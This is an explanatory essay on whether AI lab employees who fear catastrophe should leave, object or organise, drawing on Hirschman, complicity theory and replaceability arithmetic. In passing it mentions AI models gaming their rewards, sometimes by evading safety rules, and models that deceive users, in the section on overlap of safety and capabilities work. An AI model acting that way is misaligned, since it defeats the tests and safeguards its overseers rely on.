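# The Ethics of Employee Action at AI Labs: Leaving, Objecting and Organising

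## The choice facing a worried employee

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In autumn 2026, several people who had said publicly that this technology might kill many or all humans still worked at these labs. Such employees face an ethical choice about whether to leave, stay and press for change, refuse certain tasks, or act together with colleagues. People who share the same fear have reached opposite conclusions about what they ought to do.

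The question reached a wide public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Colleagues who were still at the company agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads its research on supervising advanced models, said that concern among employees rose with seniority, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In the same week, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will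 kill us all", according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. People had resigned with such warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that this time key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the warning.

By late November, employees were worried about particular models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI that were far more powerful than anything on the market. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these systems safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the training of new models to stop. In response, OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements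 could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

None of these reports is based on a count of staff opinion. Mills spoke to people inside and outside the two companies, and the insiders who talked are a small, self-selected part of two large workforces. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, claims that Coxon's view is the majority view but names only four colleagues as examples. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* were reacting to the contrary claim, also unverified, that most lab staff do not take extinction seriously.

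Outsiders often doubt that the fear is sincere. Many read Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as a blunder or as fear marketing. But Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted. Such figures are personal judgements, with no record of past cases behind them. Anthropic's share prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, but companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A better reason to take the warnings seriously is that lab staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed. The ethical question arises for any employee who sincerely holds the belief,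 whatever the company's motives.

### What labs do, and why they hesitate to slow down

A lab first trains a model on vast amounts of data, a stage called pre-training. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks by trial and error and earns a reward for passing a test. Staff examine the result, and the company decides whether to sell access or keep the model for internal use. Internal use matters because the models now help to build their successors. Anthropic says that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Many of the warnings concern recursive self-improvement, in which models design better models with less and less human involvement. No lab has achieved the fully autonomous version, according to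 Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful, cheaper or faster, for example by finding a more efficient way to pre-train a model (pre-training was Coxon's speciality). Safety work aims to keep AI systems controllable, honest or hard to misuse, for example by checking a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. A safety-minded employee is anyone at the lab who thinks its work carries a serious risk of catastrophe and wants to reduce that risk. Such an employee may do either kind of work.

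In practice the two kinds of work overlap. Reinforcement learning drives rapid gains in capability, but it also makes models better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by evading safety rules, as Mills explains. A researcher who fixes this makes the model safer to run and its training more effective. Safety work can also have commercial effects. A monitor that catches an AI agent misbehaving lowers the risk of each use, and may persuade the company to sell the agent for jobs it would otherwise have ruled out. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post about research inside the labs, takes the most pessimistic view of this overlap. The post also criticises 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, for advertising lab jobs to idealistic applicants when the jobs looked more like policy lobbying or engineering support than safety work. The dispute depends on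 a comparison nobody has measured well, between how much risk a piece of safety work removes from a model and how much sooner or more widely the company releases the model because of it.

Competition is the usual explanation for why labs carry on. In the simplest case, two labs each choose whether to race or slow down. Each would rather both slowed than both raced, since slower work leaves time to find safeguards. But a lab that slows while its rival races loses customers, investors and influence over the technology, and a lab that races while its rival slows takes the lead. Racing looks better whatever the rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had slowed together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The argument assumes that it matters a great deal who wins, because a lab that expected any winner to lose control of its system would have little to gain by coming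 first.

Coxon says that his former colleagues at Anthropic hold that premise. TechSpot quotes him as saying that they understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", and so feel bound to build the technology themselves. The companies also face more ordinary pressures. The Irish Times reported that when Coxon left, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public, both feared that an agreement among rivals to slow down might break competition law, and Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, grants that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders and rivals. But he rejects the conclusion they draw, arguing that neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is ready to build such AI safely.

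The labs are mainly reluctant to slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people at the meeting who spoke to the New York Times. Competition also does not rule out every delay. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security.

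The same logic can apply to a single career. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who sees the danger. In this scenario, OpenAI or Google would probably destroy the world even if she stayed away, and joining would earn her a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime. The page treats explanations of this kind as somewhat overdone. Incentives alone cannot explain why some people give up the salary.

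### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for this choice come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people respond when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or try to change the organisation by objecting, internally or in public, which he calls voice. He describes voice as ranging "from faint grumbling to violent protest".

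Exit shows managers that something is wrong, but not what. Voice gives reasons, but it is often harder and more stressful for the person who speaks. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a plain-language summary on a Tufts University site, adds that people who leave stop being complicit in what the group does. Complicity here means responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out or direct. Leaving ends the contribution but does not undo work already done.

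Being able to leave can give an employee's objections more weight. Managers have more reason to listen to a critic who might quit, provided the threat is credible and the organisation depends on that person. A senior researcher who has another offer and knowledge the lab could not soon replace meets both conditions, while a junior contractor on a temporary visa probably meets neither.

When leaving is easy, an organisation can also lose its critics. In Hirschman's example, a publicly funded school is declining, and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school loses the people best able to say what is wrong, has no financial reason to improve, and stays bad. Alberto, a columnist, fears that safety-minded staff will similarly leave the labs and that their work will pass to colleagues who would rather build superhuman AI than do anything else. He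 offers no data for this forecast, but the hiring market does make leaving easy. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Coxon had done earlier because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Someone who moves between labs in this way remains part of the AI race.

Sometimes exit prompts voice instead of replacing it. Hirschman conceded this in a 1993 article about East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to demand change in the streets. Something somewhat similar happened in the days after Coxon's departure, when six lab employees told the New York Times that staff were now urging senior executives to pause development. A single resignation can both remove one critic and embolden several others, and one episode cannot show which effect is usually larger.

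Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, delays exit. An attached member stays longer than others would and may use the time to press for reform, especially if she expects to be heard. A lab employee may be attached to colleagues, to the company's stated mission, or to the belief that the lab is more careful than its rivals. But managers have power over staff that a shop does not have over its customers, which complicates Hirschman's picture. A manager may treat a critic as disloyal, and loyal staff may learn to keep quiet. Later scholars therefore added toleration, in which people see the problem, stay, and say nothing. In a *Time* interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described a similar mood among colleagues who accept that the race is happening, "put their head down" and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

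### The actions open to an employee

A lab employee can exercise exit or voice in at least six ways, which differ in who finds out and what the employee could lose.

| Action | Who learns of it | What it costs the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet exit: leaving without a public explanation | Managers and close colleagues; outsiders see only a change of job | Pay, any shares not yet earned, and access to the lab's models and discussions |
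| Public resignation: leaving with a public statement of the reasons | Potentially everyone, including legislators and future employers | The costs of quiet exit, plus public scrutiny and perhaps later jobs in the industry |
| Internal objection: telling managers or colleagues what should change | Whoever hears or reads it | Time and goodwill; promotion, if managers take it as disloyalty |
| Open refusal: staying employed while openly declining work one thinks harmful | Managers, and the colleagues who must take over the task | Possible transfer or dismissal; strain within the team |
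| Disclosure to a regulator or the press | The official or reporter first; the public if either acts on it | The strain of secrecy; possible dismissal or a lawsuit if the company finds the source |
| Joint action: a letter, pledge, refusal or strike with colleagues | The participants first, then management, and often the public | Time spent organising; some risk of reprisal, heaviest for the organisers |

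How much an employee risks by acting depends partly on timing and anonymity. An Anthropic employee with unearned shares had more to lose by leaving in September 2026, weeks before the expected listing, than a year earlier. Mills's anonymous sources could describe internal debates with less risk than if they had given their names, but readers cannot tell how senior they are. Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch spoke publicly while still employed, which exposed them to more risk and gave their words more weight.

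An act that carries little risk is weaker evidence of what an employee would give up. Over 1,000 people signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, complains that most such signatories then go back to work and build more powerful AI. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the head of their company has also signed.

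The order of the steps also matters. An employee can object, then refuse, then resign. Someone who resigns first can still speak publicly or join a campaign from outside, but can no longer refuse a task or argue in an internal meeting. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, had this in mind when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She urged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

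### Permissible, best and required

Arguments about these actions often confuse three questions. An act is permissible if doing it is not wrong. It has the best consequences if no other available act would lead to a better outcome. It is required if every alternative would be wrong. A required act is therefore permissible, as long as the person has at least one option that is not wrong, but a permissible act need not be required or have the best consequences.

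Suppose a researcher at a lab tests models for dangerous behaviour, and there is nothing wrong with her doing so. A government institute in another city offers her a job where she would reduce the risk from AI slightly more, for a third of the pay. She turns it down because her children are settled at school. Moving would have had better consequences, but most people would still say that she did nothing wrong by staying, so she was not required to move.

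A researcher who forged a test result to delay a dangerous model might bring about the better outcome, but many people would still call the forgery wrong.

Strict consequentialists deny that there is any gap, because they hold that the only permissible act is one with the best available outcome. On this view, the researcher who stays for her children's sake acts wrongly. This reduces the three questions to one, which is hard to answer because it requires forecasting what the lab, its rivals and the researcher's successor would each do after she left.

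In his letter, Bengio tells researchers who truly prioritise safety that it is time to leave, but he also says that he does not pass judgement on those who stay, who have "real reasons to continue" such as access to information and resources. These statements are consistent if the letter is read as advice about what would do the most good, though it would be much harder to defend as a claim that staying is wrong.

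The separation also makes it easier to see what a given argument can settle. The claim that a replacement would do the same work is directly relevant to consequences, but only indirectly relevant to whether the work is wrong. An employee who concludes that her work on AI capabilities is wrong knows that she must stop doing it, but she still has to decide whether to resign, refuse or ask for a transfer, and whether to tell anyone why.

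## Is it wrong to help build something you think is dangerous?

Critics who say that lab employees do wrong by carrying on usually have complicity in mind. Their argument has five premises:

1. The lab imposes a grave risk on people who have not consented to it.
2. The employee knows this.
3. Her work contributes to what the lab does.
4. Knowingly contributing to such a risk is wrong without a strong justification.
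5. She has no strong justification.

If all five are true, her work is wrong. Some people reject the first premise. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, and thinks labs can reduce the later danger by paying for more monitoring and by delaying when a situation looks risky. Mechanize, a company then hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it. Even if he is right about the three years, a training technique an engineer invents today will carry over into models built after that.

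Helping to build something you think is dangerous can also be wrong even if you are mistaken about the danger. It is wrong to point a revolver at a stranger and pull the trigger if you believe one chamber in ten is loaded, even if the gun turns out to be empty. So a critic can think the talk of extinction is nonsense and still condemn people who believe it but help build AI anyway. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* calls the claims laughable when applied to today's chatbots, then complains that nearly all the technologists who make these claims keep working at the labs.

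Nobody asked the public to consent, but people impose risks on one another without consent every day. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, asked in his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. Driving is the easiest of his examples to defend. Each driver imposes a tiny risk, mostly on people who impose a similar one in return, and the law makes careless drivers pay damages. A 10% chance of human extinction is a far larger risk, it falls even on people who never use AI, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The lack of consent therefore matters a great deal if an employee's estimate is near Hubinger's, and much less if it is one in a million.

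On the second premise, employees know at most that there is a chance of catastrophe, but the revolver case requires no more than that. An Anthropic engineer quoted in Defector wrote that AI's makers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within this decade. People who write such things cannot plead ignorance. A new recruit who is undecided after hearing experts disagree has a better excuse, unless she avoids the test results for fear of what they would oblige her to do.

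### What makes someone complicit

Thousands of people work at the large labs, and most could leave without changing any model's release date. Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, wrote *Complicity* (2000) about harms of this kind, which many people cause together and none could prevent alone. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had not. If people are responsible only for the difference they make individually, then no airman is responsible for the fire.

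Kutz replaces that rule with his complicity principle, which holds that someone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, regardless of the difference she makes. She takes part intentionally if she does something as her share of the common effort, even if she doesn't want the harm. A navigator who hates the raid but plots the course to Dresden has taken part in it, while a saboteur who plots a false course has not. The replacement argument is therefore no defence against Kutz's charge, since it concerns only the difference a person makes.

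Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) they separate the complicit contributor from the main wrongdoer. The contributor need not share the wrongdoer's aim, but her act must be one that could have made a causal difference. They express how much blame she bears, before counting anything in her favour, as

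blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is her responsibility for her own act, which depends on how freely she acted and what she knew. B is how bad the main wrong is. C is the size of her contribution, including how central it was, how close it was to the harm, and whether anyone could reverse it. S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can put exact numbers into the formula, but some results follow without them. A person who had no choice has an R of zero and bears no blame. If the main wrong is as bad as the death of everyone, the product is large even when C is very small.

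Lepora and Goodin also hold that being complicit can be the right thing to do. In 1994, aid agencies fed Rwandan refugees in Zaire, where leaders of the genocide controlled the camps and diverted supplies. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, but other agencies stayed. An agency that stayed could be complicit to some degree and still have made the right choice, because the refugees needed food.

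Both accounts assume that the group or the main actor is doing wrong. If a lab is justified in building dangerous AI, its staff are not complicit in a wrong by helping to build it. Even if the lab is not justified, a particular employee may still be justified in helping, just as an aid worker in the camps may have been.

Bernard Williams gave a reason for refusing that does not depend on measuring contributions. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he rejected the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, and that our actions should come from the commitments we have built our lives around. Requiring a person to drop those commitments whenever other people's plans make it useful to do so is, in his view, an attack on her integrity. One of his examples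 is a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them.

Williams thought integrity could be outweighed. In another of his examples, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and all twenty will die if he refuses. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but that utilitarians were wrong to find the answer obvious. Whether integrity gives someone a reason to refuse also depends on their own convictions. An engineer who is horrified by her work has such a reason and an untroubled colleague does not, even though both expose the public to the same danger.

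### Three employees

Suppose three employees of the same lab each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One designs the chips the lab trains its models on, one is an alignment researcher, and one writes the safety reports the lab publishes with each release.

The chip engineer is furthest from any eventual disaster, since many other people must act before her processors can hurt anyone. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this distance reduces her contribution. But her contribution is also broad, because cheaper computing speeds up the development of every later model, and hard to reverse, because a better chip can't be un-invented. For Kutz, the distance hardly matters, because the engineer designs the chip as her part of the lab's effort to build more powerful AI. His objection would be weaker against an engineer at an outside supplier whose chips went mainly to hospitals and weather services.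 Williams's reason also applies strongly to her, since nothing in her daily work at the lab serves her wish to prevent a catastrophe.

The alignment researcher's case is harder to judge. If the lab aims to build a powerful model that works and behaves well, her work is part of what that aim requires, even if she sees herself as restraining the project. She resembles Kutz's navigator more than his saboteur, although a fairer comparison would be a navigator who took the job to steer bombers away from houses. Lepora and Goodin's formula gives her a low score for shared purpose, and the rest depends on whether her research raises or lowers the danger. Integrity may be a reason for her to stay, since walking away from the most dangerous models could feel like a betrayal if she has spent ten years trying to make AI safe.

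An employee who writes the report on a model's test results adds nothing to what the model can do. But if the company will not release a model without a report, her work is closely tied to the decision to release it. She also knows more than most people about what the tests found, which makes her more responsible. How much she contributes depends on what she writes. An accurate report of a failed test gives regulators and customers a reason to object, while one that hides the failure helps the company mislead them.

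All three could find other work, unlike many people in morally doubtful jobs. An essay on ZNetwork defends protesters outside an office of Palantir, a surveillance company, who told the engineers to quit but left the building's doormen alone. It argues that well-off people have less excuse for taking a lucrative job that does harm. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the doormen act less freely, so their R is lower.

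ZNetwork also proposes a test for who should resign at once: anyone whose own job or organisation is irredeemably bad. A reporter at a useful newspaper need not leave because of a bigoted column, but improving an organisation whose whole purpose is harmful is "like trying to improve a cup full of rat poison". If a lab is like the newspaper, the chip engineer is much more to blame than the report writer, but if it is like the poison, both should resign. The test cannot determine which of these a lab is, and a company that sells coding tools and drug-discovery software while preparing to build superintelligence does not fit either description well.

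### Does safety work add to the danger?

People who urge worried staff to quit often want safety researchers to leave too. One argument for this is that safety teams make a lab look respectable, so legislators, customers and idealistic recruits trust it more than they should. Aaronson described critics of OpenAI who thought its safety measures were mere band-aids, and probably worse than nothing if they bred complacency. Another argument is that safety research makes models more capable.

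The standard example of the second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced in 2017, several of them motivated by safety. People compare pairs of answers from a model. A second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. The method made language models follow instructions and give fewer offensive replies, but it also made them far more useful. When OpenAI tested it in 2022, people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose success drew OpenAI's competitors into a race.

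Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argued in 2023 that companies would soon have found another way to make chatbots useful, and that alignment researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could attempt harder ones. Nobody can check the first claim, because it is about what would have happened without RLHF. RLHF does show that safety work can speed up capabilities, but not that it usually does. Research on catching models that deceive their users, for instance, has less obvious commercial value.

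A bleaker argument assumes that AI will eventually fail catastrophically whatever safety staff do. Safety work that postpones the failure would then make it worse, because models would be more powerful by the time it happened. Similarly, a climber who is certain to fall is better off falling before she climbs higher. The argument holds only if failure is certain and safety work can do no more than delay it. Few alignment researchers believe both, and one who did would have little reason to do the job.

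The usual reply to these criticisms is that the lab will impose a risk anyway, and safety work reduces it. Many people who condemn the labs accept this. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recalled friends who asked how he could defend OpenAI's existence. When he asked whether they wanted him to quit his safety work there, they told him to carry on and wondered only why he didn't seem sadder about it.

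Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the lab responds to the work. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a new safeguard reduces this to 1%. If the lab releases one such model with or without the safeguard, the safeguard halves the risk. But if the lab releases three such models instead of one because of the safeguard, and their risks are independent, the total risk rises to almost 3%, and the researcher's contribution includes the two extra releases.

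An employee who writes safety reports contributes little to any release, and prevents little, if her lab ignores them. If the lab waits for her report before it sells a model, she helps to release the model by finishing the report, but she also has real power to hold it back. Her work is easiest to defend when the lab takes bad news seriously, provided she is willing to report it.

### How much risk could a good reason cover?

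Most employees who accept that they contribute will say they have a strong justification. One possible justification is the technology's expected benefit. Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that she would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2%. With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

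Some readers mistook this for a forecast. In the follow-up, Aaronson separately estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. One reader of the first post objected that no reasonable estimate of the danger could be below about 30%, which would put AI far beyond Aaronson's limit. The risk is also over the limit for an employee who accepts Aaronson's limit and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

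The Faust parameter is also only the risk that one curious scientist would accept, and other people have not agreed to it. Safety regulators are far stricter when the public bears the risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial hazard as intolerable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times that limit. Unlike an industrial plant, AI might help cure diseases, so a higher limit could be defensible, but someone would have to argue for it.

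In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that humanity must develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) if only the preferences of people now alive count. In his view, extinction is then one risk among many. Everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance, so a gamble on AI may be worth taking.

The argument supports building AI eventually much better than it supports building it quickly. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths. But if the labs used that year to cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, the delay would save 80 million lives in expectation. On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75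 percentage points, even if future generations count for nothing. Decker could answer that a year's delay would lower the risk by less than this. That is an empirical claim about safety research, and an employee who believed it would have to doubt that such research was worth much.

Other versions of the expected-benefit argument can justify almost any risk. *Suicidal Compassion* (Dan Hendrycks, 2026) accuses utilitarians at AI companies of being prepared to risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce. If artificial minds can be happy, and there could one day be trillions of them for every human, then by that standard a slightly better chance of that future would outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth. The people an employee puts at risk by reasoning this way have good grounds to reject a calculation that gives their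 survival so little weight.

### The lesser evil

Lab staff most often justify their work by saying that a less careful lab would otherwise lead, so working for the careful one lowers the total danger. Decker's explanation is that precautions take money and time, which only a company with a lead over its rivals can spare. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people is 20% if a careless lab leads and 15% if a careful one does. Helping the careful lab win would then prevent 400 million deaths in expectation.

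That is a powerful reason if the numbers are right. But the justification depends only on the gap between them, so it would work equally well at 65% and 60%. It would allow an employee to help impose any risk, however large, provided somebody else would impose a greater one. Nobody can measure a gap of five percentage points between two labs, and staff have obvious motives for believing that their own is safer. At most one lab can be the most careful, so if employees at several labs rely on this argument, most of them are mistaken. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a related worry in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He finds the plan for careful labs to stay ahead far more thoughtful in tone than open calls for American dominance, but thinks the two amount to the same thing in practice, because both encourage the supposed good side to accelerate.

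The blogger Scott Alexander opposes the demand that labs and their staff stop unilaterally. He would prefer all sides to agree on a pause, but failing that, he defends working for the better lab as the lesser evil. He compares it to voting for the less bad of two political parties, or to serving in the Ukrainian army. He considers war evil, but he would not ask good people to desert a country under attack. Nor would he ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

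Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes these comparisons and offers others. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a social media platform is killing its users, and rivals build an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe once everybody has joined. Pace asks whether anyone should reward the citizens or join the second platform.

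Alexander's and Pace's cases differ over what the better side does to bystanders. Ukraine's army, in Alexander's, fights an invader, and its victory does not threaten humanity. The second platform, in Pace's, kills its own users, however kind its founders are. If a careful lab's AI could itself kill everyone, Pace's comparisons are closer to the truth. They are a weaker guide for employees, because the Mexican case is about what a government should do when it can stop both militias, and a researcher at a lab has no such power over its competitors. Alexander's comparisons fit her better if the careful lab can make its system safe in the time its lead provides. An employee who thinks the lab has no idea how to do that should find them unconvincing.

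### Wrong in itself

Some people object to starting with this weighing of outcomes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, describes building a thing that might kill everyone as "deontologically evil". Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they lead to a better result. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist but shares the verdict in this case. He also says people need "a damn good reason" to keep building such a thing. Taken strictly, this is a weaker claim, since a good enough reason could make building it permissible.

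Defenders of the labs reply that the comparison with murder fails because a would-be murderer who holds back leaves his victim alive, while a lab that holds back may leave everyone in the same danger from another company. So, they say, the consequences have to be discussed. But someone facing a gunman can still demand that he lower his gun, even if a second gunman is waiting behind the first. Kutz and Williams would both understand this demand, which is about what the first gunman does, not how many people survive.

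Deontologists find it harder to say where the prohibition begins. A rule against ever risking a stranger's life would forbid driving, so the rule must apply only above some level of risk, and deontologists cannot avoid arguing about probabilities. If the risk is 10%, the exact threshold matters little, because hardly anyone thinks a private company may normally take a one-in-ten chance with other people's lives. The dispute is then about whether the race between labs justifies an exception.

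Judging that the work is wrong also doesn't settle whether the person doing it is bad. In the forum discussion *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry*, one contributor was willing to tell a rising researcher that the work was evil, but not that the researcher was. The contributor argued that calling someone evil closes off conversation and makes it harder for that person to change their mind gradually. The distinction matters to employees who already suspect that the critics are right, because an engineer can accept that she should stop designing chips without first deciding that she and her friends are wicked.

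## "If I leave, someone else will do it"

An engineer who has decided that she should stop designing chips may still doubt that resigning would do any good, because the lab would replace her. People use this replacement argument to make two claims. The no-difference claim is that her successor would do the work about as well, so the danger would stay the same. The worse-successor claim is that her successor would care less about the danger, so her leaving would increase it.

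Philosophers were debating both claims decades before there were AI labs. Williams described a chemist, George, who has just finished his doctorate. George is in poor health and cannot find a job, so his wife has to work, which puts a strain on their small children. In the University of Notre Dame's abridged text, *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, an older chemist offers to get George a post researching chemical weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes them. The older man is not keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will not close if George refuses. The post will go to a rival without such scruples, who will probably push the research "with greater zeal". Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious.

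Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses the same excuse. In his example, a weapons scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find this very hard to rebut.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, turned this point into a method for comparing careers. In his main example, from *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), Sophie could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire a slightly worse doctor, who would save nine. Her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't, is therefore one life a week. MacAskill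 applied the same subtraction to jobs that do harm.

### What the argument assumes

The no-difference version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the employee leaves, the lab will fill her post.
2. Her successor will do the same work about as well.
3. Hiring the successor will take nothing away from AI development elsewhere.
4. So AI will become just as dangerous, just as soon, as if she had stayed.

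People who use the argument rarely mention the third premise, and it is often false. For example, if the successor comes from a rival lab, that lab now has a vacancy too.

The worse-successor version keeps the first premise and adds that a less worried successor would make the outcome more dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with the no-difference version. If a job leaves so little room for judgement that any competent person would produce the same result, a careless successor would produce it too. But if a careful person in the job does make AI safer, it matters who holds the post.

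In George's case, the older chemist expects George to do less harm than his rival because he would do the job less well. Few lab employees are in that position. Labs try to hire the most productive applicant, so when a good researcher resigns, a slightly worse one usually takes over.

A researcher could stay and deliberately work slowly. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another owner would have, and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Glover was wary of this plan in ordinary life. A scientist who does just enough to avoid being fired has to deceive his colleagues every day, and may find it hard not to become deceptive in the rest of his life. An AI lab that tracks how its experiments perform might also notice the slow work.

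### The arithmetic of a vacancy

Suppose an employee contributes 1 unit a year to making AI more powerful. Let *p* be the chance that the lab fills her post, *k* her successor's productivity relative to hers, and *e* what the successor was contributing at a rival lab. When she leaves, the industry loses her 1 unit. It gets back *k* if the lab fills the post, but then also loses the successor's old contribution, *e*. On average, therefore,

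industry's loss = 1 − *pk* + *pe*

Suppose, for illustration, that the lab has a 90% chance of filling the post and the successor is 90% as productive, so *p* and *k* are both 0.9. If the successor comes from outside AI, *e* is 0 and the industry loses 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the successor was contributing 0.6 at a rival, the industry loses 0.19 + (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.73, almost four times as much from the same resignation.

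The second result is too high if the rival also hires someone. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a leaver and her successor because each replacement opens another vacancy, which he called the "Iteration Effect". If the rival fills its vacancy from outside AI on the same terms, it loses only 19% of the 0.6, and the industry's total loss falls to about 0.29. If every lab in the chain instead poaches from another lab on the same terms, each new loss is 0.54 times the one before. The total is 0.19 ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.41.

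| What happens to the post | *p* | *k* | *e* | Industry's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fills it | 0 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Someone from outside AI probably fills it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Someone from a rival probably fills it, and the rival hires nobody | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Someone from a rival probably fills it, and each lab in turn poaches from another | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
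| A more productive person from outside AI probably fills it | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.08 |

The last row is George's situation. The loss is negative because the laboratory would make slightly faster progress without him.

The formula also omits what the employee does after leaving. If she joins another lab, as Coxon did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, the industry gets her contribution back and may end up with more researchers than before. If she goes to a government institute that tests models, or campaigns for regulation, the good she does there is another reason to leave and could easily matter more than a fraction of a year's engineering.

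A model may take over part of a departing employee's job, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. The lab can run more copies of the model without hiring anyone away from a rival, so *e* is zero for that part of the work. People may be left with the work that is hardest to hand over, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

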